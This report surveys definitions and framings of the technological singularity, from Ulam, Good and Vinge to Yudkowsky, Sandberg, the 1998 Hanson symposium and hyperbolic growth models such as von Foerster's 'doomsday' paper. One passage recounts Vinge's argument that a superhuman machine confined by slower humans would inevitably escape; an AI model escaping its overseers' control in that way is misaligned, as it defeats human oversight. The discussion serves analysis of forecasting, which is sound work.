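# How the technological singularity is framed in forecasting and public debate

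## What people mean by the singularity

The technological singularity is a supposed point at which artificial intelligence surpasses humans and change becomes extremely fast, unpredictable, or both. Writers disagree about whether the speed or the unpredictability matters, whether the term refers to an event or a long process, and whether anything like it will happen.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans across most cognitive tasks. Definitions vary, and *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025), a study of the assumptions behind long-range predictions about AI, deliberately defines it loosely as AI that can match or surpass human-level intelligence across a range of tasks. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every cognitive field. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces better AI systems,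 and an intelligence explosion is the runaway rise in machine ability that this might cause. None of these guarantees the next. AGI could stay near the human level for a long time, and human engineers could in principle build a superintelligence without machines doing the research.

### The word up to 2005

The expectation of ever faster progress predates the computer. Fisher and Severini trace it to the American historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 extrapolated from the doubling rate of coal extraction to a general "Law of Acceleration". He later extended the law to human thought and predicted that by 2025 or earlier the rate of progress would resemble a straight line to infinity.

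The word comes from mathematics, where a singularity is a point at which a function stops behaving normally, as 1/x does when x reaches zero. Stanislaw Ulam applied it to history in *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (1958), his obituary of the mathematician, a colleague and friend of 25 years. In a single sentence that doesn't mention thinking machines, Ulam recalled a conversation about accelerating technology and changes in the way people live, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human affairs could not continue as before. Later writers often present this as von Neumann's own statement, but the phrasing may be Ulam's, since he put no quotation marks around it although he had quoted von Neumann directly in the sentence before.

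The British statistician I. J. Good brought machines into the idea. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) imagined engineers who first build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then at many times the expense one with that of a baby, and then for a little more money one with that of the baby Newton. They educate it, teach it how it works, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical successor. At that stage, he wrote, science would develop explosively, meaning far faster than any science ever had. He guessed that this would happen in 1978. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) gave the idea its standard form. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one such activity, it could design better machines,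 leading to an "intelligence explosion".

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction author, connected Ulam's word "singularity" with Good's machine. His bibliography, *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, lists a short piece in *Omni* magazine in January 1983 as his first published attempt at the subject. People cite his later paper, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), which he wrote for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. Vinge claimed that technology would soon create greater-than-human intelligence, whether through computers, large networks, close links between people and machines, or biological means, and that existing models of the world would then have to be discarded. He said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. He thought that von Neumann had probably had only "normal progress" in mind. Vinge considered superhuman intellect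 the essence of the singularity, and without it he expected only a glut of technical riches that society would never properly absorb.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the idea to a mass readership with *The Singularity Is Near* in 2005. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* reproduces his definition of the singularity as a future period, rather than a moment, in which technological change is so fast and so deep that it irreversibly transforms human life. Kurzweil placed it in the mid-2040s and described it as a fusion of human and artificial intelligence. He derived the date from his law of accelerating returns. He argued that any single technology levels off, but each successor improves faster than the last, so technology as a whole keeps growing exponentially. He also described what would come afterwards, including intelligence spreading out from Earth and saturating the universe,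 whereas Vinge held that existing models would have to be discarded at the singularity.

### Three schools

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and one of the idea's best-known advocates, found this mixture annoying. Yudkowsky (2007) sorted it into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a much bolder strong claim. He called the second school the "event horizon", but this report follows others in calling it the prediction horizon.

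| School | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect | Change follows smooth curves, usually exponential, so people can date new technologies with fair precision |
| Prediction horizon | Minds smarter than human will make a future different in kind from anything before | Only an equally smart mind could know what they would do, so the future beyond them is absolutely unpredictable |
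| Intelligence explosion | Smarter minds can make themselves smarter still, which closes a feedback loop | Each improvement triggers more than one further improvement of similar size, and ability surges to superintelligence before it meets physical limits |

Yudkowsky listed Kurzweil under the first school, Vinge under the second, and Good and himself under the third.

Yudkowsky argued that the core claims support one another, while the strong claims tend to conflict. His example is a forecaster who extends Moore's law, the long-running trend in the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to make a prediction for 2099. Making any prediction that far out contradicts the strong prediction-horizon claim. The forecast also contradicts the strong intelligence-explosion claim, because progress should outpace the old curve once research runs at the speed of transistors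 instead of neurons. Yudkowsky did not work through the remaining pair, the strong intelligence-explosion and prediction-horizon claims, but they also conflict, though less sharply. Someone who predicts that ability will surge until it reaches physical limits is describing a future that is supposed to be absolutely unpredictable. Still, one might foresee how powerful a mind will be without foreseeing what it will do with that power.

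Some of the core claims can also be true without the others. Superhuman machines could arrive, and come as a shock, without accelerating change or an intelligence explosion. Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, illustrated this with a very simple model in *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2009). In the model, human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence grows linearly, Y(t) = a + bt. Progress never accelerates and the machines don't improve themselves, but they still surpass human intelligence at some date. If people are poor at telling apart different degrees of less-than-human ability, the machines will look stuck for years and then seem to leap ahead.

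### Nine meanings

Sandberg collected nine meanings from the literature, and noted that Vinge's essay alone uses several of them:

- accelerating change, in which technology grows exponentially or faster and the economy and society change with it;
- self-improving technology, in which better tools speed up the making of better tools;
- an intelligence explosion;
- the emergence of superintelligence;
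- a prediction horizon;
- a phase transition to a new form of organisation, for instance one in which machines succeed humanity;
- a complexity disaster, in which growing interconnection brings higher payoffs and more instability until a crisis changes how the system works;
- an inflexion point, at which change stops speeding up and starts to slow down;
- infinite progress, in which the rate of progress in some domain becomes infinite within a finite time.

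The inflexion point fits poorly with the other definitions. Sandberg wrote it as a logistic equation, X′(t) = r(K − X(t))X(t), where X is knowledge, r is a growth rate and K is the most that anyone can ever know. Growth looks exponential at first, peaks at the singularity, when X reaches half of K, and then slows. Yudkowsky had already rejected this definition because it identifies a moment but includes no premises or consequences. Almost no one defends the last definition on the list, but Sandberg thinks it does much damage to the discussion, because the word "singularity" leads people to assume that the idea needs a literal mathematical infinity and to dismiss it as unphysical.

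Choosing one of the nine meanings still leaves questions of scale and speed. Sandberg (2011), in *Models of a Singularity (extended abstract)*, distinguished local singularities, in which one machine or small group pulls ahead, from global ones that involve the whole economy. He also distinguished fast singularities from slow ones, on a scale from the pace of computers to the pace of history. Two people who expect an intelligence explosion may therefore imagine different events, such as a weekend in a single laboratory or several decades of world economic growth.

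Some critics have concluded that the term should be dropped. *The technological singularity definition* (2016), a page on the website accompanying a scholarly volume, acknowledged that conflicting senses had raised doubt about whether the term means anything. Other authors keep the term but narrow it. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad took the hypothesis to be that self-improving artificial agents will soon be orders of magnitude more intelligent than an ordinary person. This definition leaves out the limits of foresight, so he could challenge the hypothesis's assumptions about growth directly. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* makes finer distinctions, based on whether runaway progress requires AI to improve only software, software and chip technology, or both of those and chip production.

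### Frames, and two questions that people run together

Authors who define the singularity in the same way can still frame it differently. The usual account of framing comes from the communication scholar Robert Entman, who wrote in 1993 that to frame something is to select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more prominent, so as to promote a particular definition of the problem, explanation of its causes, moral judgement or remedy, or some combination of these.

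Good and Vinge described the same mechanism but judged it differently. Good opened his 1965 paper by declaring that the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine. Vinge quoted Good's argument with approval but complained that Good had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. Vinge considered human extinction one possible outcome and thought competition between firms and armies made the machine so hard to stop. He thought bans would only ensure that someone else built it first, so he recommended shaping the starting conditions and putting more effort into machines that amplify human intelligence, though he doubted that amplification was clearly safer.

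The literature contains two disagreements that are easy to confuse. The first is about whether forecasting, economics or any other discipline can study the transition. The second is about what the arrival of advanced AI most resembles: the rise of the human species, a nuclear chain reaction, the spread of electricity, or the end of the world as religious movements have imagined it.

People who expect a similar amount of change can disagree about how far ahead it can be forecast. Vinge compared the coming change to the appearance of humans among the animals and thought that models would fail there. Kurzweil made comparisons at least as grand, but he drew curves and gave dates. People who expect nothing so dramatic are divided in the same way. Theodore Modis, a forecaster and persistent critic of Kurzweil, fits S-shaped curves to long stretches of history. The economist Daron Acemoglu, who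 expects modest effects from AI, shares some of Vinge's doubt about long-range forecasts and limited his own analysis to ten years.

### Transformationalists and skeptics

The political scientists Fisher and Severini divide the debate about AGI into two camps. "Transformationalists" believe that continued AI development will profoundly change society, and "skeptics" doubt that it can or will. Transformationalists include both optimists who expect AI to cure every disease and pessimists who expect it to kill everyone.

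Each camp has a strong and a weak wing, which differ in how much certainty they claim. Strong transformationalists treat the change as inevitable. Fisher and Severini place Vinge, Kurzweil and, among company leaders, Sam Altman of OpenAI in this group. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, a weak transformationalist, thinks the change is likely if technological development continues and superintelligence proves feasible, but he grants that neither condition is certain. Weak skeptics such as Modis accept long-range modelling but dispute the models. Strong skeptics, including the philosopher Margaret Boden, think that long-range predictions about technology either cannot be made meaningfully or should not be a priority.

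According to Fisher and Severini, the camps differ mostly in their beliefs about history and technological change, and much less over how present systems work. They reduce these beliefs to three questions: whether intelligence can exist outside biology and whether anyone could recognise it there; how long a period a prediction about technology may reasonably cover; and whether innovation will speed up, hold steady or stall. In their simple model of the third question, the result is stagnation if new bottlenecks outpace the innovations that would break them, and steady growth if the two keep level. The singularity occurs if innovations outpace bottlenecks, with each innovation making the next easier.

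Modis argues that Kurzweil mistakes the middle of an S-curve for an endless exponential. Kurzweil replies that they disagree only about how long the curves take to level off. Neither argument depends on how any particular AI system works. S-curve forecasts can also be wrong. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to internet adoption and expected it to level off at around 72%, though he said the figure was notional. Fisher and Severini put use in the United States at about 92% and still rising.

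Fisher and Severini's evidence comes from reading prominent authors, not from surveying researchers, and it supports a limited version of their thesis. Some of the considerations they report are clearly empirical, such as economists' estimate that research productivity halves about every 13 years and findings that models degrade when they train on their own output. Such measurements could change a reasonable person's view on the third question, even if they cannot show how long a trend will hold. Fisher and Severini also place a heavy burden of argument on transformationalists, who must defend answers to all three questions at once and, in the strong wing, be certain of each. They do not call the position untenable, but they worry that belief in it could help make it true, because states and companies that think AGI is inevitable have a strong reason to race for it.

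## The claim that nothing past the singularity can be predicted

The main argument that nothing past the singularity can be predicted comes from Vinge, who first met the problem as a fiction writer. He wanted to write a sequel to his story "Bookworm, Run!" about the first human with amplified intelligence. When he tried something similar, the editor John Campbell replied, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge concluded that extrapolation fails whenever people imagine minds greater than their own. *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, quotes his account.

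Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, the magazine version of his NASA paper, extended the difficulty from stories to history. Science-fiction writers, he wrote, increasingly felt "an opaque wall across the future". They had once placed the unknowable millions of years away, and now their most careful extrapolations ran into it soon. Vinge argued mostly by analogy with animals, but his reasoning comes down to three steps:

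1. To predict exactly what a mind will do, one must think at least as well as it does.
2. Once superhuman minds exist, their decisions will settle the course of events.
3. People therefore cannot predict events after that point.

Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* defends the first step with the example of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov. Anyone who knew where Deep Blue would move could play as well as Deep Blue by copying it, so its programmers had to give up foreseeing its moves. The principle holds only where perfect play is impossible. In noughts and crosses, anyone can learn the best replies, so a superhuman player could do no better. A reader objects in a comment on the article that a person could work through Deep Blue's calculations on paper and obtain every move. This is correct in principle but would take far too long, so the first step applies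 to people who have to predict in time and without a machine's help.

The argument is strong for particular inventions and plans. To describe how a machine designed by superhuman engineers will work, a forecaster would have to design it first. More data about past trends would not help, because the design depends on thinking that no one has done yet. A list of the devices a superintelligence will build, with dates, therefore deserves little trust.

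Being unable to predict a superintelligence's exact actions doesn't mean that people can't predict the results of those actions, or which actions are more likely. Some limits on prediction also have causes other than a lack of intelligence. AI Impacts, a research group, gives the example of a pinball whose position becomes about five times more uncertain with each bounce. After 12 bounces the uncertainty has grown by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, so an uncertainty the width of an atom has become as wide as one of the disks on the table. A superintelligence that only watched the ball would face the same limit as a human.

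### Singularities and event horizons

In physics, a singularity is a place where a model gives an infinite value. An event horizon is a boundary that no signal from inside can cross. A black hole has its singularity at the centre and its event horizon at the edge, but writers on AI often merge the two. In a typical example, a summary in ArtsJournal's *When Technology Is Smarter Than We Are* describes Vinge comparing the arrival of superintelligence to "the singularity at the edge of a black hole".

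The mathematics makes it easy to confuse a black hole's horizon with its singularity. The usual equations for a black hole that does not rotate contain a term of the form 1/(1 − R/r), where r measures distance from the centre and R is the radius of the horizon. This term becomes infinite at the horizon, where r = R, but only because of the choice of coordinates, and physicists can remove the infinity by choosing others. At the singularity, where r = 0, the curvature of space and time is infinite in any coordinates. The blog post *The event horizon is near* suggests that Kurzweil's singularity is really a horizon, because it looks like a singularity from a fixed point outside but always appears further down to someone falling in.

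In a 1998 reply to critics, Vinge said he had never meant that anything would become infinite. He had taken the word "singularity" from general relativity to mean a place where a smooth, simple model fails and a more complicated description becomes necessary. This is a modest claim, since scientists have often replaced a failed model with a better one.

The comparison to an event horizon gives the prediction claim less support than it seems to. An event horizon blocks signals from inside, but predictions don't depend on receiving signals from the future. Physicists can still use general relativity to calculate what happens to someone who crosses a horizon, and the theory breaks down only at the singularity inside.

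Bostrom relied on this kind of knowledge in 2026 when he compared entering the singularity to falling into a black hole. According to The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, he told Business Insider that people who fall in would "glide over the hole's event horizon" and lose contact with the rest of the universe forever, while noticing no change. He meant that people may be unable to tell when they have entered the singularity. That is compatible with knowing a good deal about what lies beyond it. Sam Altman has used the same image to claim that humanity has already crossed the horizon. In *The event horizon is near*, by contrast, gravity tears the traveller apart near the horizon. The outcome depends on the black hole's size, because the difference in pull between head and feet is lethal close to a small black hole but too weak to notice at the horizon of a very large one.

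### Predicting the result without the moves

Yudkowsky answers the strong claim by arguing that people can often predict where a mind's actions will lead without being able to predict the actions themselves. He calls this state of knowledge Vingean uncertainty. As an agent becomes more capable, an observer becomes less sure of its next move but more confident that it will reach its goal.

In *Belief in Intelligence*, an essay on the website Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky imagines watching Kasparov play an ordinary grandmaster. A weak player can only guess the move that he himself thinks is best, so in any given position he would guess the same move for either man. His belief that Kasparov is stronger still has content, because it lets him predict that the game will end in one of the many possible positions in which Kasparov has won. Yudkowsky compares this to being driven to the airport by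 a friend in an unfamiliar city, where the passenger can't predict a single turn but confidently expects to arrive.

Arbital makes the point more precise with an imaginary program called RandomBlue. Before each of Deep Blue's turns, an observer assigns a probability to every legal move. RandomBlue picks its moves at random using those same probabilities. The observer's forecasts of each move are therefore identical for the two programs, but he expects Deep Blue to be much harder to beat.

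The difference between Deep Blue and RandomBlue shows when one of them plays a move the observer thought unlikely. Deep Blue plays such a move only if it estimates that the move gives it a better chance of winning than any other legal move. The observer's surprise is therefore evidence that the move is better than he realised, and he should expect to do worse. If RandomBlue plays it, the move is probably poor, and he should expect to win sooner. These expectations can differ only because the observer lacks the computing power to follow every line of play to the end.

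Forecasts of this kind require knowing what the agent wants and that it can get it. The rules of chess define the goal, but no rulebook defines the goals of a future superintelligence, and if two superintelligences of similar ability want opposite things, the method can't be used to predict which will win. Arbital offers a partial solution. Engineers who found a giant alien machine containing superconducting cables could guess that it carried electricity efficiently without knowing what the electricity was for. Similarly, agents with many different goals would need energy, so some of the means they would use can be predicted without knowing their goals. These forecasts are limited, because even if a superintelligence can be expected to gather energy, what would happen to the people living where it does so remains unknown.

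Vinge used the same kind of reasoning in 1993, when he argued that nobody could safely confine a superhuman machine. He asked readers to imagine being locked up by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. Over some years of the prisoner's time, which would be minutes for the masters, he argued, the prisoner would surely find a way out. Vinge was predicting that a mind much faster than any human one would escape, without predicting how.

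### The 1998 symposium

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson organised a debate on Vinge's version of the singularity alone, because he thought that conversations about the singularity ranged too widely to test any one idea. According to Hanson's *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, he invited 34 people to comment, 13 did, and Vinge replied to them. An open discussion followed from 6 to 20 September on the Extropians email list, a forum for people interested in radical technological change. Brin, Broderick and colleagues (2013) later reprinted comments from it in *The Transhumanist Reader*. The most frequent criticism was of Vinge's claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable, whereas he was used to hearing doubts that human-level AI was possible.

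Hanson rejected the claim that posthumans would be as incomprehensible to people as people are to goldfish. Goldfish fail to understand humans mainly because they cannot think abstractly. Humans can, and Hanson thought they could follow most ideas about other minds if someone explained them in enough detail. Groups also understand things that no single member does. This is a good argument that posthumans would not remain incomprehensible forever, but it helps forecasters less, because they need the explanation before the event, when the superhuman minds may not have thought of it yet.

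His more useful argument for forecasting is that superhuman agents would still face constraints that people already understand, such as competition. When many agents compete for resources, those that waste them tend to lose ground, whatever they are thinking. Bostrom similarly commented that economic rationality would make some behaviour predictable if there were several independent agents, though he suspected there might not be.

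*Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson, 1998) describes another constraint on explosive growth, the supply of and demand for investment capital. In Hanson's account, technology determines the demand and human nature determines the supply. Even in the faster of his two modes of growth, the world's existing wealth limits how much anyone can invest. Max More, a philosopher who also took part, argued that a superintelligence would need money and the cooperation of slower organisations to change much in the physical world.

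The physicist Michael Nielsen argued that physical and mathematical limits make some predictions past the singularity possible. Relativity gives strong reason to think that no signal can travel faster than light. In 1982 two groups used only facts known since the 1920s to show that quantum mechanics forbids a machine that copies unknown quantum states, so people can discover new limits on future technology without new physics. Computer science also sets limits. For example, no program on an ordinary computer can efficiently solve Succinct Circuit Value, the problem of computing the output of an enormous circuit described in compressed form, in general. Nielsen was much less sure that anyone could forecast social and political institutions. Physical and mathematical limits rule out some futures but seldom leave only one, and the questions people care about most are usually about the futures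 that remain.

In the discussion by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), the programmer Hal Finney reversed Vinge's animal analogy to argue that people might be able to predict simple things about posthumans. Insects understand nothing about humans, but butterflies avoid them and cockroaches thrive in their houses, because the insects' instincts amount to a crude but adequate model of human behaviour. The analogy somewhat overstates how well people could predict posthumans, because evolution shaped those instincts over many generations of contact with large animals, and people have no such experience of superhuman minds.

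Michael Lorrey, another participant, argued that the singularity is a horizon that nobody ever reaches. As technology amplifies people's intelligence, they can see further ahead, so the incomprehensible part always stays in the future. Vinge agreed that a person who became greater than human might see it that way. He kept the word "singularity" because he expected a change as large as the difference between a chimpanzee and a human, and doubted that the person looking back would be the same one. He pointed out that an embryo becomes a child, but it seems odd to describe the child as an embryo whose horizon has moved. Lorrey's reply works best if human abilities keep pace with the machines, because people whose abilities stayed the same would still face the limit on prediction that Vinge described.

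Under this pressure Vinge restated his position, now claiming that superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than those of the past. He admitted that he had no decisive argument for the strong version, although his intuition still favoured it. In *Singularity*, a message to the list on 7 September, Hanson (1998) was mostly satisfied that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable", and turned to timing. Nine days later he gave up, complaining that Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes will come when there are superhumans. The complaint is fair about the milder claim, because almost any future with superhuman minds would fit it.

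### If the strong claim were true

If nobody could know anything about the world after superhuman AI, it would be unjustified to predict confidently either that intelligence will spread through the universe, as Kurzweil does, or that AI will kill everyone, as pessimists do. Giving the two outcomes even odds would be unjustified too, because a probability of one half is also a claim to know something.

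Bostrom pointed out in his comment that such radical scepticism would leave people with no reason to try to make the singularity go well, because they could not anticipate how their present actions would affect what came after it. The scepticism also undermines Vinge's own advice to shape the starting conditions. Vinge compared the task to setting off an avalanche and admitted that the right nudge may not be clear, but if nothing past the singularity can be predicted, nobody could have grounds for preferring one nudge to another.

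The claim would also rule out much of the programme in Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, which calls for advance work on specific problems, including a takeover by the people who control superintelligence, the rights of digital beings and the ownership of resources beyond Earth. Governments could take only general precautions, such as slowing development, keeping the ability to stop it and avoiding irreversible steps. They could defend these by pointing to the value of the world people already know, but could not argue that a later transition would turn out better than an early one.

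The milder claim only gives people reason to be less confident in a forecast the more it depends on the particular choices of superhuman minds. Confidence in a forecast about a superintelligence's inventions should therefore fall much more than confidence in one about the speed of light, which should hardly change.

Under either version, people can still forecast the approach to the singularity. In 1998 Vinge named signs to watch for, including lasting technological unemployment, as opposed to jobs moving between sectors, and a shift in how people build very powerful systems, from deterministic software engineering to methods that resemble biology. He would bet against a singularity if engineering stayed deterministic. Developers now train neural networks on data instead of writing every rule by hand, which fits his description fairly well. His date range of 2005 to 2030 was also a forecast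 of the approach, based on extrapolating the steady improvement in computer hardware.

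## Growth curves that reach infinity on a date

Vinge dated the approach of the singularity by extending the trend in computer hardware. Other forecasters have extended the growth of the human population or the world economy instead, and found curves that reach infinity on a specific date. Most read the infinity as a sign that growth had been reinforcing itself and that something would have to change before that date, rather than as a literal prediction.

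### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

A quantity grows exponentially when its growth rate, the percentage it adds each year, stays the same. A population N with growth rate r obeys dN/dt = rN, whose solution is N = N₀e^(rt), where N₀ is the starting size. The population doubles at regular intervals, about every 35 years at 2% a year. It becomes enormous but is finite on any given date.

Growth is hyperbolic when the growth rate itself rises with the size of the thing growing. In the simplest case the rate is proportional to N, so a population twice as large grows at twice the percentage rate:

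dN/dt = N²/C

Here C is a constant. Dividing both sides by N² gives (1/N²)(dN/dt) = 1/C. The left side is the speed at which 1/N falls, so 1/N shrinks by the same amount every year and must reach zero at some date T. This means that 1/N = (T − t)/C, or

N = C/(T − t)

The population N becomes infinite when 1/N reaches zero, at date T. If C is 200 billion person-years and the population is 2 billion, T is 100 years away. The population doubles after 50 years, then after another 25, then after another 12.5. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many fit into the 100 years.

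### The doomsday paper

The best-known date of this kind is Friday 13 November 2026. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) calculated that the human population would approach infinity on that day if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years. Their paper, *Doomsday*, appeared in the journal *Science* on 4 November 1960. Heinz von Foerster was a physicist at the University of Illinois and a leader in cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves.

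Biologists usually assumed that crowding slows growth, as it does for fruit flies in milk bottles. Von Foerster and his co-authors argued that humans are different because they communicate. People can form coalitions until the whole species is in effect one player in a game against nature, and a larger coalition may play better. The model therefore has the growth rate rise with the population N, as a₀N^(1/k), where a₀ and k are constants estimated from the data. The solution is N = K/(t₀ − t)^k, which becomes the simple case above when k is 1.

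They searched the literature, found 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958, and discarded any that seemed to be copies of others. A least-squares fit then gave

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The data had a root mean square deviation of about 7% from this curve, and the uncertainty in the date was 5.5 years either way, so doomsday could fall anywhere from 2021 to 2032. This margin reflects how closely the old estimates fit the curve. It depends on the same law continuing to hold, so it doesn't measure the chance that the law will fail. The 0.87 in 2026.87 corresponds to the middle of November, and the 13th was von Foerster's birthday. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, calls the choice of day a joke.

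The three authors wanted to intensify the dispute over population control. They sided with the optimists on food, since technology had kept people fed for a hundred generations, and predicted that their great-great-grandchildren would be "squeezed to death" instead of starving. They proposed a "peoplo-stat", a population thermostat that would keep births equal to deaths. In 1960 this would have meant halving the birth rate, to just over two children per family.

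It is still unclear how seriously von Foerster and his co-authors meant the paper. The historian Alan MacEachern, in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, asks whether it was a warning, a satire of population fears or a mathematical parlour trick. Von Foerster had trained as a magician, defended the paper with a straight face, and never wrote about population again. The paper could be both a joke and a warning, because an absurd result is a good way to show that a trend has to end. He and his co-authors also ran the curve backwards for fun, and found a population of one about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

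### Why population left the curve

The table compares the formula's population figures with the actual population. The last column gives the growth rate the formula requires, which is 0.99 divided by the years left until 2026.87.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) | Growth rate required by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.5% a year |
| 1974 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 1.9% a year |
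| 1987 | 4.7 | 5.0 | 2.5% a year |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 | 3.7% a year |
| 2020 | 27 | just under 8 | 14% a year |

World population stayed above the formula's curve for three decades and fell below it only around 1993, according to IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction*. Its growth rate had peaked at about 2.3% in 1963. The formula required only about 1.5% at that time, so the slowdown took decades to show in the totals, which were still ahead of the formula in 1987. Growth fell from 1.8% a year in 1988 to 1.25% in 2005, according to Do the Math's *Watching Population Bomb* (2024). Over the same years, the formula required growth to rise from 2.5% to 4.5%.

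Demographers say the prediction failed because of where the growth came from. In Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026), the economic demographer Dean Spears explains that sanitation, nutrition and the germ theory of disease kept more children alive. That gain can happen only once, because death rates cannot fall below zero, and parents whose children survive tend to have fewer of them. Dalkhat Ediev, a demographer at a research institute near Vienna, makes a similar argument in Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht*. He adds that limits on human fertility would eventually have stopped growth from following the curve, and that people turned out to have a peoplo-stat already, since almost everywhere they want about two children.

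The economist Javier Birchenall reassessed the paper in *Science* in October 2026 and gave the formula more credit than Spears does. According to Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026), he found that hyperbolic growth predicted population better than the conventional projections of the 1960s and 1970s, which were repeatedly too low. Spears may be right that specialists had the better explanation, but the formula made better forecasts for about twenty years. That record therefore did little to show that the law behind the formula would last.

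Birchenall argues that von Foerster treated a passing phase of demographic history as a universal law. He gives the same warning to people who now project falling birth rates forward until the planet is empty. He also applies it to AI. According to Tiroler Tageszeitung, he thinks current rates of progress may be real and important without inevitably leading to endless acceleration.

### From people to ideas, and then to machines

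In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer formalized von Foerster's loose idea of a coalition against nature. His basic model assumes that land is fixed and any surplus food goes to raising more children. Output is AN^α, where A is the level of technology, N is population, and α is between 0 and 1, so each additional worker adds less than the one before. Output per person, AN^(α−1), stays at subsistence, so population can rise only as technology improves. It grows at 1/(1 − α) times the growth rate of technology.

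Kremer then assumed that each person has the same chance of inventing something that everyone can use, so that technology grows at a rate gN, where g measures inventiveness per head. Population must therefore grow at a rate gN/(1 − α), which gives the equation dN/dt = N²/C again, with C = (1 − α)/g. Population reaches infinity in this model because of two ordinary assumptions, that more people have more ideas and that better technology supports more people.

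He also used a natural experiment to test the link between people and ideas. Rising seas after the last ice age cut off the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and little Flinders Island from the Old World and from each other. If ideas come from people, the larger regions should have advanced further and supported denser populations by about 1500. The regions ranked as predicted, with the Old World first and Flinders Island, whose inhabitants had died out, last. The evidence is suggestive, but it covers only five cases, and the regions also differed in their crops and animals.

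David Roodman, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, applied the idea to world output in 2020. In the simplest version of his equation, without randomness, output Y obeys dY/dt = sY^(1+B), where s and B are constants. If B is zero, growth is exponential. If B is greater than zero, Y^(−B) falls linearly to zero, so output starting at Y reaches infinity after time 1/(BsY^B). Roodman added random shocks, which give each simulated path its own date. When he fitted the model to estimates of output going back to 10,000 BCE, half the simulated paths had reached infinity by 2047. He took the infinity as a sign that the model leaves something out, such as finite natural resources.

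The randomness in Roodman's forecast makes it represent uncertainty better than a single date, because it shows how widely history could have varied under the same law. But the spread, like von Foerster's margin of 5.5 years, assumes that the law still holds, and there is some reason to think it doesn't.

The blogger Scott Alexander plotted how long the world economy took to double in his Slate Star Codex essay *1960* (2019), which he labelled very speculative and credited largely to a conversation with the AI researcher Paul Christiano. The doubling time shortened for thousands of years, on a trend that would have reached zero in the early 21st century, but stopped shortening around 1960. Alexander argues that population growth had led to more technology, which in turn supported more people, until falling fertility broke the second link. In his account, richer societies used their wealth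 to build machines, which could not invent things, instead of raising more people who could.

Alexander argued that AI could restore the loop, because money could buy more AI systems, which could do the research that produces more money. This would require AI researchers that people could add without limit, but they would not need to be much smarter than humans. A reader commented that AI would make human researchers more productive long before it replaced them. Alexander agreed, but doubted that this would be enough for hyperbolic growth. If one AI doubles a scientist's progress, he argued, a second will not triple it.

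By this argument, research that kept speeding up as spending rose would restore the old pattern, but a large one-off gain in research productivity would not. Alexander expected some other bottleneck to stop growth before it reached infinity, though he thought things could get very strange first. The period since 1960 is a weak point in his case. Rich countries put a growing share of their people into research, so the number of inventors grew even as fertility fell, yet economic growth didn't accelerate. He suggested that discoveries become harder as people use up the easy ones. If so, AI would have to add researchers fast enough to overcome that as well.

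### One curve or several jumps

Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford, objected in 2020 that the evidence for one long hyperbola is much weaker than the graphs suggest. The estimates for ancient times are too unreliable to show whether growth accelerated smoothly or jumped a few times, such as with the spread of farming and the Industrial Revolution, and stayed roughly steady in between.

The sources of the old figures support his complaint. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) traces many well-known series back to the same six datasets. Kremer, for instance, relied mainly on a 1978 compilation by McEvedy and Jones, with United Nations figures for 1920 onward and a 1960 paper for dates before 10,000 BCE. Because such series share sources, agreement between them adds little evidence. The figures for ancient output are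 weaker still, because they depend heavily on the population estimates and on an assumed income close to subsistence.

Growth must have accelerated at some point. *The lost millennium* points out that growth of 3% a year could not have lasted much more than a thousand years, because projecting it further back would imply an economy too small to feed anyone. This shows that growth was once much slower, but not whether it accelerated smoothly or in jumps.

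The choice of axis can also hide the difference. Alexander's horizontal axis shows years before 2020 on a logarithmic scale. An ancient Egyptian data point from 1000 BCE sits 3,020 years from the end of that axis, and moving the end to 2220 would increase the distance by less than 7%. Such points can hardly show which century the line is heading for. Alexander nevertheless claimed that an Egyptian or Roman economist would have extrapolated to the early 21st century, give or take a century or two. Von Foerster and colleagues similarly thought Charlemagne could have dated doomsday to within 300 years. Birchenall, by contrast, found that an observer in 200 BCE who extended Neolithic trends would have expected today's population by the year 1000.

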